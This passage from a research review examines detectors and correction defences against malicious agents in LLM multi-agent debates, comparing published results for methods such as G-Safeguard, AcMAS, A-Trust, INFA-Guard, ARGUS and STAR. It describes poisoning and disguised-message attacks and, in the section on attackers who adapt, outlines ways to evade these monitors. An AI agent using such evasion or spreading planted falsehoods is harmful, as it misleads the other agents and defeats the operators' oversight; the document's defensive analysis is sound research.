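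These results deserve some weight, because researchers presenting a rival detector have little reason to overstate how well the older ones work. But "stealthy" may mean something weaker here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues disguised the text that went into the compromised agents, but they report no embedding distances for the messages that came out, so those messages may have been easier to separate from benign ones.

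The false-positive rates were also high, at 20 per cent for G-Safeguard and 30 per cent for BlindGuard. G-Safeguard caught 82 per cent of attackers, so with one attacker in a group of eight, only about 37 per cent of its flags would be correct. Its performance varied widely between runs. When agents worked at their own pace instead of in shared rounds, AUROC fell to 0.71 for G-Safeguard and 0.55 for BlindGuard.

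Plausible falsehoods are also harder to detect than crude ones outside multi-agent systems. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether similarity scores, including embedding distances, can reveal when a language model's answer contradicts the documents it was given. When the false answers were taken from other questions, the detector caught 96 per cent of them with no false alarms. To catch about 95 per cent of the errors that language models made themselves, it had to wrongly flag 50 to 100 per cent of the correct answers, depending on the dataset.

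GPT-4o-mini judged the text of the answers directly on the collection where embeddings did worst. It caught 67 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the correct answers. Sinha estimates that embeddings would wrongly flag about 78 per cent of the correct answers at the same detection rate. The texts therefore contained evidence of the errors that the embedding scores did not reflect. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, and it covers unintended errors rather than errors written to evade a detector.

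### Small models, fixed formats and home-made attacks

Zhang and colleagues measured the distances, the fading of the signal and the effect of density only with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. Llama was also the easiest of the three models to mislead. On MMLU, the near-benign attacks lowered its score by 26 points, compared with 11 for Qwen3-4B and 12 for GPT-4o-mini. Agents that are misled less often will repeat fewer false claims, so the signal would probably fade more slowly in groups running on the other two models. Current frontier models may be even harder to mislead, but as attackers they could also write more convincing imitations of benign messages.

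The researchers designed the attacks with these detectors in mind, which is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses but doesn't show how often real attackers would find the same ones. They ran the detectors with the settings their developers recommended, where these existed, and they describe no retraining on near-benign messages. Retraining might have caught more attackers but also flagged more honest dissenters, because benign agents that disagree are already far apart.

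On MMLU, every agent had to reply with brief reasoning and one letter. This fixed format makes messages more alike, which helps an attacker blend in, but it leaves few ways to do harm other than arguing for a wrong letter. In a software project, a programmer and a tester write very different texts even when both are honest, so a detector would face more variation among benign agents. An attacker may also do more harm in such a project. Xie and colleagues found that a single disguised attacker lowered accuracy most on open-ended tasks, such as writing code and biographies, and less on multiple-choice questions.

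## Signals from inside the model: token confidence and activations

Embedding-based detectors work from finished messages. While writing a message, a language model also produces a probability for every possible next word and, inside its layers, numbers called activations. One defence uses the probabilities to measure token confidence, and another uses the activations. Both beat embedding-based detectors in their developers' tests, but no attacker in those tests tried to fake either signal.

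### How to score a message by its model's uncertainty

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability p. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads these probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one token, 1 when it splits the probability evenly between two tokens, and 2 when it splits it evenly among four.

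Zhang and colleagues average the k highest entropies in a message and convert the result into a confidence score, which falls as the average rises. They don't give their value of k or the exact conversion. The example below uses k = 2 and a confidence of 1/(1 + average), with messages of the form "Jupiter has the shortest day".

| Entropy of each word | Planet | has | the | shortest | day | Mean of the two highest | Confidence |
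|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (Jupiter) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Agent 4 (Saturn) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.40 |

Agent 1's model gave "Jupiter" a probability of 90 per cent and one other word 10 per cent, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. Agent 4's model gave four planets 25 per cent each.

Averaging only the highest entropies prevents filler from masking an agent's uncertainty. If agent 4 added ten completely predictable words, the mean over all its words would fall from 0.60 to 0.20, almost the same as agent 1's 0.19, but the mean of the two highest would stay at 1.50. However, long honest messages tend to score worse than short ones because they contain more words about which a model might be uncertain.

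A defence can use the score to withhold every message below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, nobody would read agent 4's message. Alternatively, it can deliver each message with its score and tell the readers to discount messages with low scores. This keeps an unsure but honest agent in the discussion, but it relies on the readers to use the scores sensibly. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents state their own confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers note that stating confidence doesn't guarantee that other agents use it well, so they trained their agents to do so.

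There is no obvious reason for a malicious agent's messages to have low token confidence. A real attacker's prompt names the answer to defend, so the model should give that answer with high confidence. Any low confidence would have to come from inventing reasons for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier findings that low token confidence often goes with incorrect output. The score therefore measures how reliable a message is, so an honest mistake can score as badly as a deliberate lie.

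### What the confidence defence achieved

The table gives the percentage of questions that groups answered correctly under near-benign attack with the confidence defence. The figure in brackets is the share of the accuracy lost to the attack that the defence recovered.

| Language model | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7 (53%) | 77.7 (67%) | 56.0 (62%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.9 (62%) | 90.5 (93%) | 87.3 (91%) |
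| GPT-4o-mini | 71.9 (62%) | 89.6 (61%) | 70.0 (79%) |

The confidence defence beat G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN in all nine combinations. On MMLU with Llama, for example, it reached 52.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 39.3 for G-Safeguard and 38.8 with no defence. Without an attacker, it changed accuracy by between −2 and +7 points. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for withholding and labelling, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

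The gains again varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On MMLU with Llama, the defence raised accuracy by 41 points under the conspicuous attack and by 26 under the near-benign attack that shifts its messages gradually. It added only 9 points under the attack whose messages lie closest to benign ones. Those messages contain ordinary reasoning apart from a short instruction to choose the wrong letter, so they may have little effect on the model's token confidence. A filter for such instructions might work better here. Under the attack that makes benign agents disagree, the gain was 7 points, and the resulting accuracy was within 3 points of G-Safeguard's, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, an attacker that chose the most damaging of the four attacks would leave accuracy at 46.8 per cent with this defence, compared with 30.2 per cent with either embedding-based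 detector.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well token confidence separates attackers from benign agents in each round. The figures appear to be AUROC values, like their embedding scores.

| Round | Near-benign, messages withheld early | Near-benign, nothing withheld | Conspicuous, nothing withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

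In round 1, token confidence is a much better signal than embeddings, which scored only 0.60, but it also weakens once the false claim circulates. By round 3 it is little better than chance unless the defence has been withholding messages from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to discussions in which every agent's writing becomes noisy or conflicted.

An AUROC of 0.84 still means many false alarms. If the scores followed the bell curves used earlier for embeddings, a detector that caught 80 per cent of attackers would also flag about 29 per cent of benign messages. With one attacker among eight agents, about 29 per cent of the flagged messages would come from the attacker. The defence may still raise accuracy because the benign messages it withholds are often wrong.

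### Confident falsehoods and honest doubt

A model can assign high probability to a false statement. In the 2024 experiments of Ju, Wang and colleagues, the attacker altered a model so that it treated a false claim as true. There is no particular reason to expect low token confidence when such a model repeats the claim. A benign agent that has read a false passage may also repeat it with high confidence, because text already in the context is easier to predict than new text.

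Confidence in tone is different from token confidence. Zhang and colleagues told their conspicuous attacker to use confident, affirmative language, yet its low token confidence still exposed it. They told the near-benign attacker to keep its tone "tentative but insightful", and hedging may give a model more words to choose from. Some of the signal could therefore come from how they phrased the attack. An attacker that stated its claim flatly, as an encyclopedia would, might be harder to catch.

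Filtering messages by token confidence would also put honest critics at a disadvantage. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one GPT-4o-mini agent argued for an essay's score and another challenged the argument. Through most of the response, the critic's average token probability was about 0.05 lower than the advocate's. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judged which responses contained severe failures, such as invented evidence. Confidence identified these failures with an AUROC of 0.80 for the advocate and 0.63 for the critic. A single cut-off would therefore reject critics' responses more often, even though low confidence is weaker evidence of a problem in those responses. The results cover only essay scoring and one pair of models from the same family.

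By contrast, *PropGuard*, a defence that uses a language model to diagnose suspicious agents, instructs that model to treat genuine uncertainty as a reason not to mark an agent as compromised. It judges uncertainty from the wording of the message rather than from token probabilities, but an honest agent that is unsure could still pass this check and fail one based on token probabilities.

### AcMAS: distance from normal activations

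Xu and colleagues' detector, AcMAS, uses activations instead of probabilities. It takes the vector of numbers, h, in the model's last layer when the agent writes the final token of a message. Because a model computes each token from everything before it, h partly reflects the prompt, the messages the agent has read and its own reasoning.

The method starts with runs that contain no attack. AcMAS scales each activation vector from these runs to length 1 and averages them into one vector, μ, which stands for normal behaviour. It then scores an agent by its cosine distance from the average:

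d = 1 − cos(h, μ)

AcMAS flags the agent if d is above 0.12. AcMAS needs no examples of attacks to build the average, and about 50 benign runs were enough to bring it close to its best performance. But Xu and colleagues used labelled attacks to choose the cut-off. In groups that work in shared rounds, AcMAS also updates the average after each round, keeping 70 per cent of the old value and taking 30 per cent from agents it has not flagged.

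A flagged agent stays in the group. AcMAS moves its activation towards the average and has it write the message again:

h(new) = h + λ(μ − h), where λ = (d − 0.12)/(0.35 − 0.12)

The distance of 0.35 also comes from labelled attacks, 95 per cent of which lay within that distance of the average. The value of λ cannot exceed 1. An agent at a distance of 0.20 gets λ = 0.35, so its activation moves about a third of the way towards the average.

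AcMAS scores each agent separately, so it doesn't need the communication graph or a completed round. Xu and colleagues tested it on gpt-oss-20b agents under prompt, tool and memory attacks. When agents worked in shared rounds, its average F1 was 0.94 out of 1, against 0.72 for G-Safeguard. When agents worked at their own pace, AcMAS scored 0.93 and G-Safeguard 0.43. For this second setting, Xu and colleagues headline 0.93 against 0.38, but 0.38 matches the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, which makes the gap look larger than it is against G-Safeguard alone.

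An operator would benefit most from fewer false alarms. On commonsense questions in shared rounds, AcMAS caught 95 per cent of attackers and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of benign agents. With one attacker among eight agents, about 77 per cent of its flags would be correct, compared with 37 per cent for G-Safeguard.

### Steering an agent back

The case for keeping a flagged agent is strongest when agents have different jobs. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, five agents handled different steps, such as finding documents and choosing evidence. Under memory attack, the group completed 96 per cent of tasks when AcMAS corrected flagged agents and 68 per cent when G-Safeguard isolated them.

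"Completed" means that the group produced a final output, right or wrong. The exact-match score is more informative because it counts correct answers. It was 62.1 per cent without an attack, 4.4 per cent under attack, 35.5 per cent with G-Safeguard and 61.9 per cent with AcMAS.

Xu and colleagues also had AcMAS isolate the agents it flagged instead of correcting them. Task completion fell from 98 to 68 per cent, and the attack success rate rose from 5 to 15 per cent. Since the detector was the same, the loss comes from isolation. But the 68 and 15 per cent figures are identical to G-Safeguard's, which is odd because the two detectors have very different error rates.

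The correction works better than one would expect from its description. When λ is 1, an average over old runs completely replaces the agent's last-layer activation, which determines the next token. That average contains nothing about the current question, and Xu and colleagues don't explain how a fully corrected agent finds the right answer.

They illustrate the correction with a question about where J. R. R. Tolkien was born. An attacker plants a record saying he was born in England, and after correction the group correctly answers South Africa. The model could have learned that fact in training. If the information had been available only in the poisoned record, as might happen with a company's sales figures, moving the activation could at best have weakened the false claim, without supplying the true one.

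### What the activations may reveal

An agent can be far from the average for reasons other than lying. In the memory attacks, Xu and colleagues gave attackers, but not benign agents, a prompt that told them to answer from supplied passages and convince the others. AcMAS might have detected this difference in prompts. Giving benign agents the same prompt with true passages would test that explanation, but Xu and colleagues report no such control.

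Results on new tasks support this concern. Xu and colleagues built the average from benign runs on commonsense questions, then used it on tasks from InjecAgent, the collection of tool attacks. AcMAS flagged every benign agent, and still did so after they added 100 benign runs from the new task to the original 100. With 200 added runs the false-positive rate fell to 16 per cent, and with 300 to 7 per cent. On PoisonRAG, a set of memory attacks, the rate also started at 100 per cent but fell to 19 per cent with only 100 new runs. They suggest discarding the old average and building a new one from 50 to 100 runs, which takes little effort if the operator notices the change and can be sure the new runs are clean.

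Other studies find relevant information in activations, though how much depends on what researchers look for. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested simple classifiers on the activations of eight open-weight models. The classifiers detected whether an agent had read a hidden malicious instruction, with an AUROC above 0.90 even for unfamiliar attacks. This does not show that the agent was compromised, because it may have read the instruction and ignored it.

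Deception by the agent itself seems harder to detect early. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), a detector used activations to predict whether an agent would later deceive. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the earliest point to 0.80 after ten steps. A three-round debate might end before such a signal became useful. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) cites early-warning studies that found weak signals in activations and notes that text-only methods often match them.

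### Why two studies disagree about G-Safeguard

In two ICML 2026 papers, Xu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 for G-Safeguard against "stealthy" prompt attacks, while Zhang and colleagues find that embedding scores perform close to chance against near-benign ones. The papers used different tests, so their results need not conflict.

| | Xu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
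| What the attacker disguises | The text fed to the compromised agent | The messages the agent sends |
| Language model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Questions | Commonsense and school mathematics | MMLU |
| Share of agents compromised | 0 to 40% | Not reported |
| Score evaluated | G-Safeguard's output | An unspecified embedding or outlier score |
| AUROC | 0.92–0.94 | 0.50–0.60 |

The most important difference is probably how the attack is defined. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the question is whether hertz measure pitch, and the injected text says that pitch also depends on context and harmonics. The injected text reads like an ordinary passage, but G-Safeguard scores what the agent writes, and the agent may argue insistently from that passage. Zhang and colleagues instead told the attacker to borrow other agents' keywords and use common sentence structures, so the disguise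 applies directly to the text that a detector embeds.

Training could explain much of the rest. Xu and colleagues don't say which labelled attacks they used to train G-Safeguard. If they included the stealthy ones, the detector had already learned to recognise them. Miao and colleagues found that its AUROC fell to about 0.6 on an unfamiliar type of attack. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any retraining on their near-benign messages.

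The scores may not be comparable either. Zhang and colleagues call theirs "an embedding/outlier score", which may not be the output of a trained G-Safeguard. In Xu and colleagues' results, TAM and another general-purpose anomaly detector, neither trained on labelled attacks, had AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.52 on the stealthy prompt attacks. Embedding methods that don't use labelled attacks can therefore fail in both studies, although BlindGuard, which doesn't use them either, reached 0.80 to 0.82.

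Agreement among benign agents could also be part of the explanation. Without an attack, Xu and colleagues' groups answered 98.9 per cent of commonsense questions correctly, so a false answer would stand out. Zhang and colleagues' Llama groups scored 65 per cent on MMLU. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because G-Safeguard also reached 0.92 on HotPotQA, where the groups' exact-match score was 62.1 per cent.

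The two studies are compatible if G-Safeguard can recognise the messages that Xu and colleagues' attackers write but not messages that imitate benign ones. Researchers could check this by training G-Safeguard on each kind of attack and testing it on both. The same experiment could include AcMAS and token confidence, which neither team compared.

### A-Trust: another model's attention

Token confidence and AcMAS both need data from the model that writes the message. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) develops A-Trust, which instead uses the attention weights of a separate model that reads the message. Attention weights describe how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a text. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and different heads respond to different features.

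For every message, A-Trust has Llama-3.1-8B read the task, the conversation so far and the message. It averages the attention that each of the 32 heads gives to the message, which produces one number per head. Six simple classifiers then estimate the chance that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. To train them, He and colleagues used more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had only one of these faults.

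Factual errors were the hardest to detect. At its chosen cut-off, the classifier for false statements caught 91 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 33 per cent of the other messages. The other five classifiers caught 93 to 99 per cent of bad messages and wrongly flagged 2 to 10 per cent of the others. He et al. suggest that the reading model sometimes lacks the knowledge to check a fact, so they use Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google Search for borderline cases.

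With this help, the system caught 77 to 85 per cent of malicious messages in a false-claim attack taken from *NetSafe*, across three graphs and four question sets. In attack-free runs where the group had answered correctly, it flagged 7 to 10 per cent of messages. On physics questions in a complete graph, the attack raised the group's error rate from 39.6 to 63.9 per cent, and A-Trust lowered it to 46.8 per cent. It is unclear how much attention and the web search each contributed to these results.

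A-Trust also works when the agents run on closed models. With GPT-4o agents and Llama still processing their messages, it detected 79 to 89 per cent of malicious messages across several attacks. But Llama receives only the text, so A-Trust can't detect uncertainty in the sender's model that the message doesn't show. It may retain more of the text's content than a text embedding does, but a malicious message that imitates a benign one closely enough could still pass.

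### Access and attackers who adapt

An operator can compute token confidence for any model it runs itself. It can also do so for some commercial models whose providers return token probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. AcMAS requires access to a model's activations, which in practice means using open-weight models. Xu and colleagues argue that many organisations keep sensitive tasks on such models anyway. They tested only groups in which all agents shared one model; in a mixed group, each kind of model would need its own average. If an outside company runs an agent and sends only finished text, the operator can use neither method. Token probabilities reported by the company would not solve this, because a dishonest company could invent them.

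Even an attacker who controls only the prompt might defeat token confidence. The attacker could write the false message and tell the agent to copy it word for word. The model would then assign a high probability to each token, and the message would receive a high confidence score. The operator could instead use an independent model to calculate how predictable the message is. In tests by He and colleagues, one such measure, perplexity, caught only 43 to 65 per cent of malicious messages, though it raised fewer false alarms than A-Trust.

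AcMAS could be vulnerable to gradual change. An attacker that stays just below the cut-off pulls the next round's average in its own direction. With one attacker among eight unflagged agents, its share of the new average is 0.3/8, or about 4 per cent per round, so the attack would need many rounds. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested adaptive attacks and suggest stricter checks on which activations enter the average.

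An attacker could practise evading A-Trust on a similar scorer, built from the public reading model and the training data that He and colleagues have released. They consider attempts at evasion unrealistic because an attacker can't see A-Trust's own scores. Their system also removes an agent if it flags more than 80 per cent of the agent's messages over the last 20 questions. This rule caught every attacker in their tests and removed no benign agents. An attacker that lied on only half the questions would have about 45 per cent of its messages flagged and would usually stay in the group.

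None of these attacks is hard to try. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a malicious agent trained to persuade a group stayed effective under existing defences. Tests with fixed attack prompts therefore probably overstate how well internal signals would protect against an attacker that can practise.

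## Correcting claims and adjusting trust instead of removing agents

Cutting off an agent stops its messages, but benign agents that have already accepted its false claim keep repeating it, and the group loses any other information the agent had. Several newer defences keep the agents connected and either rewrite false messages or change how much weight agents give one another. In their developers' tests, correction usually worked better than removal. But correction mostly relies on a language model to detect the falsehood, and an attacker can choose claims that the model cannot check.

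### A separate label for misled agents

INFA-Guard, which Zhou and colleagues published in January 2026, sorts agents into benign, malicious and misled. With only two labels, a detector must either let a misled agent such as agent 2 keep spreading the spacecraft story or cut it off, even though it is honest and had the right answer one round earlier. The third label can also help find the attacker, because an agent that switches to a false answer probably has a malicious or misled neighbour.

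Like G-Safeguard, INFA-Guard starts from text embeddings. From the second round on, it represents each agent with three vectors: the embedding of its latest message, the change since its previous message, and the average over all rounds. Agent 4 argues for Saturn in both rounds, so its embedding should change little. Agent 2 moves from Jupiter to Saturn, which should change its embedding more. A graph neural network combines these vectors with information from the agent's neighbours to estimate the probability that the agent is malicious (a) and the probability that it is misled (m).

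During training, an extra penalty discourages the network from calling an agent misled when nobody nearby could have misled it:

penalty = m × (1 − highest a among neighbours)² × (1 − highest m among neighbours)²

If an agent has m = 0.8 and no neighbour has an a or m above 0.1, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.52. If one neighbour has a = 0.9 instead, the penalty falls to 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.006.

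INFA-Guard applies the same idea when it is in use. Sometimes it labels an agent misled but finds no malicious or misled neighbour. It then relabels the agent benign if the agent is more than two links from any suspected attacker and its probability of being misled is not rising. Otherwise, it flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour. This rule assumes that false answers always come from an attacker, directly or through other agents. If agent 1 adopted agent 3's honest mistake about Neptune, INFA-Guard might therefore flag an innocent neighbour.

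### Replacing attackers and rewriting misled agents' messages

INFA-Guard replaces each agent it classifies as malicious with a copy of the benign agent that has the lowest attack probability. The copy takes over the replaced agent's links, so the graph's structure doesn't change. Agents classified as misled stay in the group, but GPT-4o rewrites their messages.

The agent that INFA-Guard copies can have a low attack probability and still be wrong. In the worked example for G-Safeguard, agent 3 had the lowest probability, 0.04, because it worded its mistake calmly. With those probabilities, INFA-Guard would replace agent 4 with a second agent 3, and the round-1 vote, which Jupiter had won, would become a tie between Jupiter and Neptune. Copying also works poorly in groups whose members have different jobs, since a second programmer can't do a missing tester's work.

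Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-Guard with the same attacker prompts that Wang and colleagues used for G-Safeguard. The table gives the percentage of agents that were wrong or malicious after three rounds in random graphs.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B, no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, commonsense | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
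| False claims, general knowledge | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 58.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
| False claims, arithmetic | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tool attack | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Memory attack | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

INFA-Guard lowered the rate by 33 percentage points on average, which is the "33%" in the paper's abstract. G-Safeguard lowered it by 27 points, so the third label and the new remedies together add about 6 points. The largest gains over G-Safeguard, of 11 to 13 points, are for false claims on commonsense questions with Qwen3-235B agents and for tool and memory attacks with GPT-4o-mini agents. INFA-Guard does no better than G-Safeguard on arithmetic.

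Some of the gain may come from GPT-4o's own knowledge, because it is instructed to remove misleading content and "give the correct answer", while G-Safeguard only cuts links. The researchers could separate this effect from the rest of the gain by using GPT-4o to rewrite the messages that G-Safeguard flags. When they removed parts of INFA-Guard one at a time, performance fell most without the remedy. But they don't report how accurately the detector distinguishes malicious agents from misled ones.

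The defence adds few tokens because it calls GPT-4o only for agents that it labels misled. Agents read 7 per cent more tokens and wrote 9 per cent more. The defence also worked in larger groups without retraining, cutting the share of wrong or malicious agents from 21 to 9 per cent with 20 agents and from 17 to 9 per cent with 50. But it needs labelled conversations for training and at least one round of messages before it can act.

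### ARGUS and the MisinfoTask benchmark

INFA-Guard uses agents' embeddings to decide which agents to treat. In *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Mi and colleagues (2025) present ARGUS, a defence that instead has a language model check what the messages claim. They tested it on their own benchmark, MisinfoTask, which contains 108 tasks such as planning, analysis and reading code. Each task comes with a false claim, four to eight invented arguments for it, and the facts that refute them. GPT-4o drafted the tasks and people reviewed them.

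Three to six agents work on each task. A planning agent divides up the work, and a final agent reads the whole conversation and writes the result. In one task, five agents must plan how to raise a country's share of renewable energy from 15 to 50 per cent in 15 years. The false claim in this task is that wind power needs far more land than every other renewable source and is therefore mostly unsuitable for a national grid. The supporting arguments cite made-up blogs and industry reports.

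Suppose an attacker has altered one agent's prompt, and that agent writes to another agent: "Industry reports show that wind needs more land than any other renewable. We should leave it out of the plan." ARGUS would handle the message as follows.

1. Before the first round, ARGUS counts how many of the shortest routes between agents run along each link. In a four-agent chain, for example, the link from agent 2 to agent 3 lies on four such routes and the link from agent 1 to agent 2 on three. It then places a correcting agent on the busiest links. In the main tests, it watched all links but one.
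2. The correcting agent intercepts the message and goes through it sentence by sentence. The first sentence makes a factual claim. The second is a recommendation, which it doesn't check separately.
3. It compares the claim with what its own model knows. Turbines occupy only a small part of a wind farm, farmers can use the land between them, and biomass needs more land per megawatt. It records a contradiction and states how confident it is.
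4. It rewrites the message. The new version might say that wind farms cover a wide area but leave most of it free for farming, so land use is no reason to exclude them. It drops the unverifiable reports and explains the correction, so that the receiving agent is more likely to accept it.
5. If the errors look deliberate, the correcting agent also writes down what the attacker seems to want, such as "make the planners reject wind power". Before the next round, ARGUS compares the embedding of this guess with every sentence that the agents have sent, then watches the links that carried the most similar ones.

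In the last step, ARGUS scores each link, giving 60 per cent of the weight to similarity to the suspected goal and 20 per cent each to the link's position in the graph and the number of messages it carries. It ignores similarities below 0.4. If the closest sentence on a link had a similarity of 0.7, it would add 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to the link's score, while a similarity of 0.3 would add nothing.

### How well ARGUS worked

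GPT-4o graded the final results. "Misinformation toxicity" is a score from 0 to 10 for how much a result reflects the false claim, and task success is the share of results close enough to a reference solution. Without an attack, toxicity was 1.3 and 87 per cent of tasks succeeded. The table averages Li and colleagues' results across four language models and three kinds of attack.

| Defence | Toxicity | Task success |
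|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 70.8% |
| Instruction to re-examine one's own work | 4.4 | 72.2% |
| G-Safeguard | 3.9 | 70.7% |
| ARGUS | 3.4 | 78.0% |

G-Safeguard reduced toxicity but did not raise task success, likely because an isolated agent can't deliver its part of the task. ARGUS reduced toxicity and raised task success, which supports correcting messages when agents divide up the work. Xu and colleagues found the same advantage when AcMAS corrected agents' activations instead of isolating the agents.

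Even so, ARGUS undid only about 38 per cent of the rise in toxicity. Giving the correcting agent the true facts lowered toxicity by only another 0.2 points, so some false content still reached the final result. It may have come through the final agent, which reads the log of the whole conversation, including the attacker's messages.

Under prompt attack, toxicity was 3.5 with the full ARGUS system, 4.5 without the step that moves the correcting agents between rounds, and 4.9 with no defence. Li and colleagues don't explain why this step had such a large effect, which is puzzling because it should matter little if it only decides which single link goes unwatched.

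The benchmark also suits the defence because its false claims contradict facts that a well-trained language model should already know. ARGUS would have more trouble with agent 4's story that a spacecraft has just remeasured Saturn's day, because a model can't rule out a recent discovery from memory. The correcting agent is instructed to mark such claims as uncertain or, if they aren't essential, to leave them out. This might weaken the story, but the agent would treat a genuine discovery the same way. The researchers acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of new or changing information.

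### Checking sentences when attackers cooperate

Most tests use attackers that ignore one another. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets each attacker read its allies' latest messages. If a language model judges the allies' arguments to be strong, the attacker endorses them, which makes it look as if more agents are coming to agree on the false answer. Otherwise, the attacker comes up with a new argument.

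The researchers tested this attack on groups of five agents, two of them malicious, that discussed each question for three rounds and then voted. Cooperation lowered the share of correct group answers from 35.7 to 30.3 per cent on average. The effect varied by language model. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 53.5 to 39.3 per cent for GPT-5-Nano but only from 73.8 to 72.0 per cent for Qwen-Plus.

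The STAR defence splits every message into sentences. In a single call, a language model marks each sentence as true or false, gives a confidence score from 0 to 1, and writes a correction for each false one. The agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidence scores for the sentences marked false. If the suspicion score exceeds a cut-off, STAR inserts the corrections into the message and leaves the agent out of the final vote. The other agents still receive its true statements.

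In one example, the question is why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer is "concert", but the attacker argues for "building". The checker accepts the first two sentences of the attacker's message, which are about lighting, sound systems and the demands of a modern concert. It rejects only the last sentence, which wrongly infers that the building's need for electricity matters most.

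The checker was only 0.4 confident that this sentence was false. Luo and colleagues note that language models tend to be less sure when they call something false than when they confirm something true. Adding up such scores also penalizes long messages. Three sentences rejected at 0.4 confidence add up to 1.2, more than a single blatant lie rejected at 0.9, so a long, speculative but honest message could look worse than a short false one.

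The next table gives the percentage of questions the groups answered correctly, averaged over three language models and three question sets. In Challenger and Inspector, an older method, agents question one another's messages and a separate reviewer corrects them. For the defences that call a language model, the last column compares the tokens used per question with those used by an undefended group.

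| Defence | Independent attackers | Cooperating attackers | Relative token use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 30.3 | 1.0 |
| Challenger and Inspector | 47.7 | 43.3 | 1.4 |
| ARGUS | 49.3 | 47.7 | 7.7 |
| BlindGuard | 55.9 | 48.2 | – |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5 | 59.3 | – |
| STAR | 70.0 | 69.6 | 2.0 |

STAR did best by a wide margin and performed almost as well when the attackers cooperated. ARGUS did worse than G-Safeguard here, although it had done better on MisinfoTask. Isolating an agent leaves no work unfinished on these quiz questions. ARGUS also lets the attackers keep their votes, and having two of the five votes gives them a large advantage.

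G-Safeguard beat STAR in only three of the 18 combinations of model, question set and attack, all with LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles. A false step in a logical argument may be harder to catch than a false fact, because each sentence can be plausible when read alone.

STAR both corrects messages and excludes suspected agents from the vote. Luo and colleagues tested each measure separately, and correction helped more. Averaged over both attacks, groups answered 33 per cent of questions correctly without a defence, 45 per cent when STAR only excluded suspects, 64 per cent when it only corrected their messages, and 70 per cent when it did both.

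A checker that can correct an answer can often answer the question itself. If the checker alone scored more than 70 per cent on these questions, an operator wouldn't need the group. The main results don't include that comparison or a false-positive rate, although STAR caught more than 70 per cent of the malicious agents in every setting.

### Changing how much agents trust one another

An operator can also leave messages as they are and reduce the influence of unreliable agents. Abedini and colleagues do this by asking the agents questions whose answers the operator already knows. The operator scores each agent on these questions and sets the trust weight that its neighbours should give it. Agents then read these weights together with their neighbours' messages.

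The opinion model gives a rough estimate of how much reducing trust in an attacker could help. Suppose six agents form a complete graph, with one attacker and five benign agents that have a stubbornness of 0.2. If each benign agent trusts its five neighbours equally, it gives the attacker a weight of 0.2, and the benign agents' opinions settle at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is the attacker's position. Reducing that weight to 0.1 lowers the result to 0.29, and reducing it to 0.02 lowers the result to 0.07.

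Under the same model, trust weights would not help against an attacker at the hub of a star. Each outer agent's only neighbour is the hub, so it gives the hub all its trust regardless of the hub's record. A low trust score in the prompt might make a real agent more sceptical of the hub, which corresponds to greater stubbornness in the model. But for the trust weights themselves to reduce the hub's influence, an operator would have to give the outer agents other neighbours.

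Trust scores follow an agent's accuracy, so an honest agent that is often wrong loses influence too. This helps if the aim is a correct answer, but a low score does not prove malice. The method also needs a central operator, which the researchers acknowledge is a change from the rest of the study, where they assume an open network that nobody controls. They report that the defence works, even against attackers that adapt to it, if the operator chooses suitable settings for the agents. Adaptation is still the obvious danger, because an agent that recognises the test questions can answer them correctly and lie on the rest.

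Other methods judge agents during the task, without test questions. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed monitoring a group by evaluating each agent. Zhou and colleagues object that such methods rely on a single measure, such as whether an agent's answer is correct, and so often confuse misled agents with attackers. This confusion does less harm if the system lowers its trust in an agent instead of removing it, because a misled agent should have less influence while it repeats the false claim. It becomes a problem if trust does not recover after the agent drops the claim.

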